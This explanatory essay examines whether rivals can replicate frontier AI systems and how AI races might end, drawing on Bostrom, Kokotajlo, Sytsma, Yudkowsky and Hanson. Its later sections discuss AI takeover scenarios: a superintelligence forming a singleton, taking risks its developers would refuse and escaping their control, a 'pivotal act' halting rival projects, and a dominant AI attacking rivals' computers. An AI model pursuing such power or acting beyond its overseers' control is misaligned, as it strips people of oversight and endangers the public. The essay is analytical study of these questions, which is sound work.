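# Whether rivals can build their own AI once a first one exists, and what that means for AI races

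## What a rival needs in order to build a comparable AI system

A handful of companies build AI systems at or near the frontier, the highest level of capability any developer has reached. When one of them raises that level, others may be able to follow, including organisations that have never built such a system. How easily they can follow affects how hard developers race and whether an agreement among them to slow down could hold.

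On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of this arrangement, forecast that such capabilities would spread before long, perhaps to developers with no commitment to deploying them safely. Alex Stamos, who once led security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that it would take about six months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to catch up in finding bugs.

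Any other developer reading the announcement had to judge whether it could match the model, and if so by what route and how soon.

### Three routes to the same capability

A rival can get a comparable AI system in three ways, which have very different requirements. It can obtain the leader's model itself, by getting the file of its weights, the long list of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has this file can run the model. Sometimes the developer publishes it; otherwise someone has to steal it. The rival can also train its own model on the leader's model's answers, a technique called distillation. Or it can build a model independently, using its own chips and data, and methods it has worked out or read about.

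| | Obtaining the weights | Training on outputs | Building independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (chips, data centres, power) | Enough to run the model, none to train it | A training run, starting from a base model good enough to learn from | The full training run and the experiments that come before it |
| Data | None | Many of the leader's answers, and so access to its model | Very large collections of text and code |
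| Methods | Software for running the model | Known training techniques | The leader's methods, or others that work as well |
| Skilled people | A few engineers, plus a thief if the file is secret | A competent training team | Researchers, and specialists in making thousands of chips work together |
| Money | The cost of chips to run it on | Chips and access fees | By far the most |

A developer can build an AI system partly independently and still benefit from rivals' models. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems, in January 2025, rivals suspected distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer, told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not be completely sure this had not happened, but that other labs' replications suggested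 the method worked without OpenAI's outputs. The method still needed a strong base model, which DeepSeek had trained on public web data. Its researchers acknowledged that this data could have included text from rivals' models, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reported.

### How the requirements grow with scale

Two older language models from OpenAI, GPT-2 and GPT-3, give a good sense of which inputs delay a follower. Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on interviews with AI researchers, crudely describes a trained model as code plus data plus compute.

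OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. The training text came from the public web, and the computing needed to replicate the model would have cost an outsider between $25,000 and $50,000. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who had barely used the tools before, tried to replicate it during his semester vacation. He spent about 200 hours on it, using OpenAI's published code, which he estimated was 80% of what he needed, and free computing from Google. His model was considerably worse than the original, which another researcher attributed to too little training data and probably some poor settings. That August, two graduate students at Brown University put a better, full-size replica online.

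GPT-3 was harder to replicate than GPT-2. Leahy worked on this replication too, with a loose collective called EleutherAI. GPT-2 had fitted on a single chip, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, a job he thought five to ten good engineers could manage. EleutherAI had the engineers but could not get enough chips through Google's free scheme, and by December 2020 it was ready to give up. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company, then offered to buy the hardware, but a global chip shortage delayed the deliveries. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters. GPT-3, by then two years old, was still nine times larger. Shevlane uses the term "compute moat" for the protection a developer has when rivals cannot get enough chips.

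Building a frontier AI system has since become more expensive. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, far faster than chips became cheaper, because developers kept buying more of them. Training a frontier system often cost tens of millions of dollars in compute, and a data centre of the kind that houses the largest clusters could cost several billion to build. These figures are already old. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a model of these costs to argue that when more efficient methods first make a new capability possible, only the largest investors in compute are likely to be able to use it. Smaller developers may catch up later on tasks with a performance ceiling, where extra compute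 stops adding much. One of their examples is face recognition, which has very low error rates.

Skilled people look like a lower barrier than chips, though the evidence is thinner. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that people who had graduated within the past year or two filled most of the company's core technical posts. The University of Technology Sydney's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, which carries his comment, also describes his staff as free to use ample computing resources. Also in 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in India that it was "totally hopeless" for a start-up with around 10 million dollars to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models. DeepSeek's R1 is little evidence of what such a start-up could do, because it came from an outsider with young researchers and plenty of chips. Commentators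 read too much into R1 when they dug up Altman's remark on its release. Windows Central, which reported their reaction, also reported that Altman called the model impressive, particularly for the price.

### What developers can share and what they cannot

Economists call a good non-rival when one party's use of it leaves no less for others. The economist Paul Romer gives chemical processes and chip designs as examples, because the first unit costs a lot to produce and every later one costs nothing. Training methods, software and weights are also non-rival. Two companies can run the same algorithm at the same time, and a thief can copy a weights file without removing the original. Chips and electricity are rival goods. While one company is using a chip for a training run, another company cannot use it for its own.

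The things a rival needs also differ in what economists call excludability, which is whether the owner can keep other people out. A developer can keep a method secret for a while, but nobody can recall it once it is public. The owner of chips, however, can cut a user off at any time. The United States did something like this in late 2026, when its Commerce Department tightened the rules on how data centres elsewhere in Asia rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had postponed its releases as a result, and that data centres in the region now had idle chips that Chinese developers could not rent.

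A shortage of chips also limits how useful a stolen or published model is to a rival. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving many users takes thousands. A rival with the leader's weights and a tenth of its chips could run the same model, but far fewer copies of it.

A follower also benefits from knowing that something worked. In a December 2024 post quoted in EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, Altman wrote, "It is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works." He added that doing something new and risky is extremely hard. The post read as a criticism of DeepSeek, so he had an obvious interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound. A developer that does not know whether an approach will work has to spread its compute over several and may abandon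 the right one too early. After a rival succeeds, it can commit to one approach and keep going, and it has a score to aim for.

How much a first system helps rivals depends on what the leader discloses. GPT-2 was released with code, while the Mythos announcement included test scores and examples of what the model had found, but no instructions for building it. A leader can also delay disclosure. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company told anyone outside to expect it.

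### Whether a rival can arrive, and whether it can arrive in time

People arguing about AI races often confuse whether anyone else can build a comparable system with whether they can do it before the leader has used its lead.

How much a follower's success matters depends on how long the leader needs to achieve its goal. That goal might be a base of loyal customers or, at the extreme, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevent anyone else from ever catching up. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious follower needs 6 months to catch up. If the leader needs only 3 months, the follower catches up 3 months too late to make a difference. If the leader needs 24 months, the follower catches up with 18 months to go, and the leader must do most of its work while facing an equal competitor, even though replication is just as easy in both cases.

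Mythos Preview looks more like the 24-month case. Anthropic said that defending the world's software infrastructure might take years, and Stamos thought defenders had about six months before attackers got comparable tools. On those estimates, most of the work would remain at that point, although every flaw repaired in the first weeks is one fewer for attackers to use.

"Six months behind" can mean two things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. People usually mean the backward-looking lag, because it doesn't require a forecast.

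A follower's lag can be measured as the time since the leader passed the follower's current level or as the time the follower takes to reach the leader's level, and the two figures can be far apart. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. scaling01 put it at about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that American models had passed that level roughly 5 months earlier. Mythos Preview scored an estimated 161. If the best Chinese models stay on trend, they will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the Mythos announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The two figures would agree if both sides improved at the same constant rate. They differ when the leader jumps above its own trend or improves faster than the follower. The 11-month figure is less reliable than the 5-month one because it depends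 on a converted score and an extrapolation.

### Which system counts as "the first AI"

People may mean quite different systems by "the first AI". One is the first system to reach a given level, such as finding software flaws as well as an expert. Developers produce such systems several times a year, and which one leads changes over time and depends on the task. In late 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Google's Gemini 4 models led until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon beat them on many benchmarks, though one of Google's models stayed ahead on a test of business tasks.

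Others mean the first system that can automate AI research by designing and training its successors. Its owner could use it to develop the next model, and rivals would then have to catch up with a leader whose progress was speeding up. Still others mean the first superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task, whose owner might need very little time to take advantage of a lead.

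The answer may differ among these cases. A person can consistently believe that every new chatbot will have imitators within a year and that the first superintelligence will have none. The record of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Kimi K3 is direct evidence only about the first system at a given level, and applying it to the other cases requires further argument.

### Races, and three views of how they end

A technology race is a contest in which each party benefits from reaching a capability before the others and can get there sooner by spending more or taking less care. This creates a trade-off between speed and safety, because a rival may overtake a developer that spends months on testing and safeguards.

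A lead eases the trade-off because it lets the leader slow down for a while without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Amodei's limit is best read as a forward-looking lag, because a leader that waits needs to know how long the others will take to catch up.

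Leahy faced a small version of the same choice in 2019, when he planned to publish his copy of GPT-2. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe, talked him out of it. The researcher said the model itself could do little harm, but a norm of caution would matter once labs had dangerous systems and a reason to rush them out. The Brown students released their copy about two months later.

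There are three main views of what happens when the stakes are higher. One is that the first builder can keep rivals out, either because its lead keeps growing or because it uses the system to stop them. Another is that rivals will follow whatever the leader does, so a developer that holds back only gives up its place. The third is that developers can agree to hold back, as long as each has good reason to believe the others are doing the same.

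## The view that the first builder can keep rivals out

People who think the first builder can keep rivals out are mostly thinking of superintelligence or AI that automates research, rather than current chatbots. The best-known argument comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could dictate the future. Katja Grace summarised his chapter on the question for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014).

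He starts with how far ahead the leading project is. In the historical cases he looked at, it was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. A lead of that size is often harmless, because the leader does not get very far in a few months.

Bostrom then supposes a fast transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, perhaps because the AI improves itself. If progress speeds up along the way, a project that starts the transition slightly late could be far behind when the leader finishes. For example, if capability doubled every week, a project ten weeks behind on the same path would have about a thousandth of the leader's capability. If capability doubled once a year, it would have about seven eighths. Watching the leader closely might not help the second project much, because it could need months to change its own approach.

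A large enough lead over its rivals gives a project a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. The size of the lead depends partly on the speed of the transition, but also on how easily ideas spread, whether a government seizes the project's winnings, and how easily a project that is far ahead can stay ahead.

Finally, the leader has to use its decisive strategic advantage to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A leader could have the advantage and never do this. A singleton could prevent a rival from arising without having to run everything.

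Most doubts concern the fast transition. Grace notes that few people expect one project to dictate the future, often because they don't believe a single project could become more capable than the rest of the world in less than a month. If a project could do that, the rest of the argument is fairly strong, but otherwise a lead of a few months looks like the leads that companies gain and lose all the time.

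Bostrom's definition also doesn't specify how the leader would keep the others out. It could become so much richer that they can't afford to compete, or it could control the supply of chips. It could also use force, by threatening rivals militarily or breaking into their computers to sabotage their work. A leader might have one of these powers without the others.

### Whether a gradual transition could be enough

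In a reply to Bostrom that appears in Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group usually sells or leases what it has, since a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

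That number depends heavily on the budget. A project spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to produce as much, so the objection is weaker against today's largest developers than it was against a small laboratory in 2014. The point about selling doesn't depend on the developer's size. Grace adds that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it in a bid for power, even though writing must have looked like a good way to speed up self-improvement.

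In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, accepted Christiano's view that the future would be something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

His evidence came from military history. He used the Elo system for rating chess players, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He said iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 so obsolete by 1860 that one new ship could beat all the old ones together. He argued that in a dogfight against planes 30 years older, the newer planes could keep winning until their ammunition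 ran out. He also pointed out that a few technologically advanced states had divided most of the world among themselves, and that any one of them could have taken far more if the others had not resisted.

Kokotajlo concluded that since industrialisation, a country with a 30-year lead could have taken over the world, although no country ever had one. The equivalent lead would be 3 years if progress were 10 times faster, and about 4 months if it were 100 times faster. Technology projects already have leads of that length.

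These comparisons are rough, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian. A country sent back 30 years would arrive with its factories, trained soldiers and weapons, whereas an AI company 4 months ahead might have little more than better software. Still, a short lead plausibly matters more when technology is changing quickly.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could keep its lead. Projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use the published ideas, so the one with the most secret ideas has the most ideas overall, even if the rest of the world discovers far more. In this model, the leader does not have to out-innovate everyone else combined, which answers Christiano's main objection that it would have to.

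He also had answers to the obvious ways in which secrets get out:

- **Spying.** He did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because technology was moving faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.
- **Selling.** A company does not have to sell its best technology if investors or a parent company will pay its bills. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary at the time, was losing something like a billion dollars a year.
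- **Coalitions.** The followers could share their research and shut the leader out, but he thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI progress depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face.

England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but people smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would do better, since secrets are much easier to keep in one company than in an entire economy.

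### Kokotajlo's mistake

A few months later Kokotajlo realised that the argument had a serious flaw, which he set out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

In a made-up example, two projects each gain access to 10 new ideas a year, and the leader is 3 years ahead because it has 30 ideas that the follower lacks. General progress then speeds up tenfold, mostly because of published ideas, so both projects gain 100 ideas a year. The leader's 30 extra ideas now put it less than 4 months ahead.

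The original argument assumed that the leader would still be 3 years ahead after progress sped up, and that 3 years would now be enough for a decisive advantage. But a 3-year lead at the new pace is 300 ideas, the same as a 30-year lead at the old pace, and the leader is only 30 ideas ahead. Speeding everything up has brought the leader no closer to having a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were providing 90% of both cars' acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

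He concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout such a period would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. Some advantages could help the leader, such as attracting the best staff and more investment, or lobbying for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market, but they would have to be very strong.

In his review, Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 4 months to 3 years would probably be decisive in a fast-moving world, and that such leads are common. But he gave up the claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of maintaining one. He also suggested that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the transition would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage. The 30% figure is a guess, but the share matters because a leader that relies mostly on its own secret discoveries can keep its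 lead in time, while one that relies on public research will probably lose it.

Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could take the government over through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

### How an economic lead could grow by itself

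A leader might get richer faster than its followers even without a sudden jump or a military victory. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when this would happen. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that keeps widening, where nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter.

The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

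- **Technology (x):** how good each bloc's AI is.
- **Deployment (z):** how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy.
- **Hardware (h):** how much capacity each bloc has to run it.

Some versions add a gap in other capital, such as factories and equipment. Each gap is the leader's value minus the follower's on a logarithmic scale, so zero means that the two are level. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, two equations describe what happens next:

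Yearly change in x = λx · x + β · z

Yearly change in z = ρ · x + λz · z

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λx is negative, the technology gap closes as followers copy and catch up. A value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens because the leader's AI helps it build still better AI. Sytsma assumes that λz is always negative, because followers eventually adopt what works. The other two terms link the gaps. β is how much wide use improves a bloc's AI, and ρ is how much improvements in AI increase its use.

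The lead erodes if λx + λz is below zero and λx · λz is greater than β · ρ. Roughly, catching up has to be stronger than the loop in which better AI gets more use and more use makes it better. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product for catching up is 0.0625 and the product for the loop is 0.005, so the lead disappears. In another, both λ terms are −0.2, while β and ρ are 0.9. The products are then 0.04 and 0.81, so the lead grows even though followers copy quickly.

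When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its chips can run, which slows it down at first. But it is also richer, so it can spend some of its extra income on chips, use more AI and become richer still. If μ is the strength of the effect of income on hardware, and λh is the effect of the hardware gap by itself, the lead compounds when β · μ is greater than λx · (λh + μ). A chip shortage can therefore hold the leader back or protect it from competition, depending on how much of its income the leader reinvests. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment in other capital delays the widening of the lead but does not prevent it.

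Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. The lead eroded in only about a fifth of them, whether the head start was 3 months or 24. A longer head start mainly widened the eventual gap. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In about 96% of these extreme cases, AI sped up its own improvement (a positive λx). Most of the others resulted from reinvestment in hardware.

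The 80% figure depends on the ranges Sytsma chose and is not the probability that a lead will compound. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in five out of eight draws the technology gap widened by itself from the start. He let β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence on what they should be. Their product averages 0.25, while λx · λz can be at most 0.108 when both are negative. So when hardware is plentiful, the chosen ranges strongly favour a growing lead. Sytsma says the results are not forecasts. The model is useful for its conditions, which show what someone would have to measure to know whether a real lead was growing or shrinking.

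He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength set of measures against the leader's technology and hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of runs without self-improving AI, but only 6% of runs with it.

A leader can gain a decisive economic advantage without keeping rivals out. Sytsma says explicitly that such an advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone, and in his model the follower also has AI, though less of it and of lower quality. That may be close enough to exclusion if the concern is market share or industrial power. But a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income could still be a problem if one dangerous system anywhere could cause a catastrophe.

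### A lead for one country

Some of the most influential versions of this view are about countries rather than companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first and protect their lead from China, largely for military reasons. His essay "The Free World Must Prevail", part of the series *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence could very quickly produce decades of progress in military technology.

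Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The coalition still destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

The war is better evidence than Kokotajlo's imaginary battles because it happened. It shows how much such a lead helps against an opponent without nuclear weapons, once the leader has built the equipment and trained people to use it. But China has nuclear weapons, and a country that designs better weapons with AI still has to manufacture them. Both facts make it less certain that a lead in AI would become a military lead before the other side responded.

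Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a more modest claim. It argues that if the United States and its allies act quickly, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China in frontier capabilities. Anthropic put the American lead at the time at several months or more, and proposed extending it with tighter controls on chips, measures against the copying of American models, and support for American AI exports.

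Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has taken these steps and its lead is 12 to 24 months and growing. When an American developer releases a model as significant as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has not acted and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also puts its AI to use faster, which could outweigh the remaining American lead.

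Anthropic wants a lead to provide time for democracies to set rules for the technology, and more influence over how China handles safety. It does not claim that the leader could win for good, and it rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line. On this account, followers still arrive, only a year or two later. The plan also would not stop anyone in the United States. The companies at the frontier in Anthropic's favourable scenario are all American, and they would still be racing one another.

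Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells access to its models, and the policies would weaken Chinese competitors and make its products harder to copy. In the favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies have almost no customers outside a small group of autocracies. This interest is a reason to look for independent support, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but it does not show how an advantage in chips translates into a lead of 12 to 24 months.

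### Stopping everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, also concludes that rivals must be kept out, but for the opposite reason. He does not think a leader's advantage will last by itself. In 2022 he argued that within about two years of the leading developer becoming able to build an AI that could destroy the world, several weaker actors could do so too. Someone would therefore have to stop them, even if the leader was careful or built nothing at all.

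He calls an action that would achieve this a "pivotal act". *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* explains the term as the developer of an AI with the right goals using it to halt all competing projects, without waiting for anyone's agreement. This is the most demanding way to keep rivals out, since it has to work against every project in the world. By the end of those two years, the leader would need an AI powerful enough to stop everyone and trustworthy enough to be given the job.

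Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how much harm a single later system could do. If one uncontrolled AI would be fatal, slowing most rivals down is useless in the long run. But if the leader's systems could protect people against weaker, later ones, the leader would not have to stop every project, and a temporary lead might be enough to prepare defences. Kokotajlo suggested that a project with a decisive advantage might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects instead of taking over the world.

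### Whether a leader would dare, and whom it could miss

A first builder with the power to stop rivals might not use it. The United States did not use its monopoly on atomic weapons in the 1940s to take over the world. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, Walker attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain a dominant AI.

Risk is one such consideration. In a comment on Grace's post, Larks imagined offering the American government a 50% chance of world control and a 50% chance of destruction, which it would probably have refused. An AI with no particular fear of losing might accept. A human leader would also need to be confident that the advantage was decisive, and could not safely test this. Hesitating would give rivals more time to catch up or prepare a defence.

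Bostrom thinks that for reasons like these a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. This answers the objection, but if the AI is willing to take risks that its developers would refuse, they may not be in control when it wins. Anyone hoping that a particular company or country will keep rivals out has to explain why its human leaders would use their advantage, or why an AI acting for them would stay under their control.

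A leader that decided to act would first have to find its rivals. Bostrom expects governments to be able to monitor large AI projects fairly easily, but a small project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace. The authorities might not even look, for example if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. Larks concluded that a government would find it easier to take over the most successful projects than to ban every project. The successful ones hire well-known experts and go to conferences, while someone working in a basement could escape notice.

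How hard it is for the first builder to keep rivals out depends on what it costs to build a comparable system. As long as that takes a data centre costing billions of dollars, rivals have few places to hide one. If better methods and cheaper chips later let small groups build such a system, the leader would have far more people to watch. Stopping every project once would then not be enough, because new ones could keep starting as costs fell.

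The leader might not have to catch every secret project before it releases an AI. Sebastian Hagen, another participant in the discussion, argued that a dominant AI with a large enough head start in hardware could contain a rival AI even after its release, by attacking the rival's computers without attacking any people. If he is right, a small secret project is much less of a threat to the leader. But the leader would have to keep its hardware lead permanently, and be sure that a newcomer could not do serious damage before it was contained.

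## The view that rivals will follow whatever the leader does

On this view, a leader's advantage is temporary, and nothing the leader does will stop others from getting the same capability later. The economist Robin Hanson argued for it in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected many developers to advance together, each borrowing from the rest, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single AI might go from unnoticed to dominant within weeks by improving itself.

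### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret, uses each generation to build the next, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could form a set of tools that rapidly improved one another. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, but his tools never made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the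 early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's failure shows that a head start in ideas is not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people still had to do the inventing when they used Engelbart's tools. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how much each improvement helps produce the next. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

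Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor outdoes the others. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards that help them understand what has leaked, and when firms buy from one another, since a winner's suppliers gain too. Hanson saw an encouraging historical trend toward smaller gaps. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

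Yudkowsky accepted these factors but doubted that AI systems could share what they had learned. He argued that if two systems independently formed a concept of an apple, each would store it in effectively a different language, so a developer would find it easier to let its own system learn from the beginning. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible designs and then converge, after which loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can pool their improvements.

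Hanson looks right about sharing, since a language model can learn from another model's answers through distillation even if the two store their knowledge differently. His record on how to build AI is mixed. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and developers have since come much further with roughly that method than he expected. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, which language models do by training on human text.

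Hanson (2023) later argued in *What are reasonable AI fears* that very sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader pointed out that the first two may go together, since an AI that could improve itself might also advance suddenly. If so, the combination of all three is less unlikely than it would be if they were independent.

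The size of the community outside the leading project matters less if that project's AI can think much faster. Yudkowsky observed that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred researchers can do in a hundred years. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest while people do most of the research, since they work at roughly the same speed everywhere.

### More developers can reach a level, and the leader moves past it

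Even without leaks, rivals can follow because training gets cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown write the performance of a model as a function of the money spent on its training compute:

p = f(i)

Here p is performance, i is the investment in dollars, and f improves over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. The **access effect** is that a fixed level of performance requires less investment over time, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The **performance effect** is that a fixed investment buys better performance over time, so developers who already spend the most can reach new levels.

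Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dollar buys twice as much effective training every year. The leader spends $1 billion on a model, a follower spends $125 million, and a small group spends $1 million. If the leader's first model counts as 1 unit of effective training, the three can afford the following:

| Year | Cost of matching the leader's first model | Leader | Follower | Small group |
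|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 3 | $125 million | 8 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 10 | About $1 million | 1,024 | 128 | About 1 |

The follower can match the leader's first model after 3 years, and the small group can match it after 10. But the follower stays 3 years behind the leader, which still has 8 times as much effective training.

The leader can pull further ahead by spending more. If it doubles its budget every year while the follower's stays the same, the leader has 64 units in year 3, when the follower has 1. In year 5 the follower has 4 units, which the leader had in year 1, so the follower is now 4 years behind. However, the follower still reaches each level as early as it would have without the leader's extra spending.

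Returns to effective training usually diminish, so a model with 8 times as much may be only slightly more useful. A slight advantage can still be worth a lot in direct competition. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of financial trading, where being marginally faster than everyone else can bring most of the profit. Methods also don't reach everyone at once. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

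A leader could therefore stay ahead and still be unable to prevent others from reaching any particular level of capability. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government that wants to track progress towards human-level AI can concentrate on the few largest and most expensive systems. She argues that a government that wants to stop people using AI to engineer smallpox has to control a fixed level of capability, which more people can afford each year.

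### The argument against holding back

Many people conclude that a leader should not slow down, because it would lose its lead and its rivals would build the technology anyway. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of AI. He said China's government saw AI as a way to control its population, and he wanted American companies to build AI as fast as they could. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point that year in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He saw no reason to wait, because waiting would only lead to a more Chinese version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

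President Trump took the same position in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei had called for AI developers to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed. Reporters in Ireland asked Trump about it the next day. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he said there could be guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that he said would not happen. He also said that winning would help address the risks.

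The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that on 14 September Trump went further and called the companies' concerns "a hoax". If they are a hoax, there is no reason to slow down whatever China does, so the argument about rivals is needed only if some of the dangers are real.

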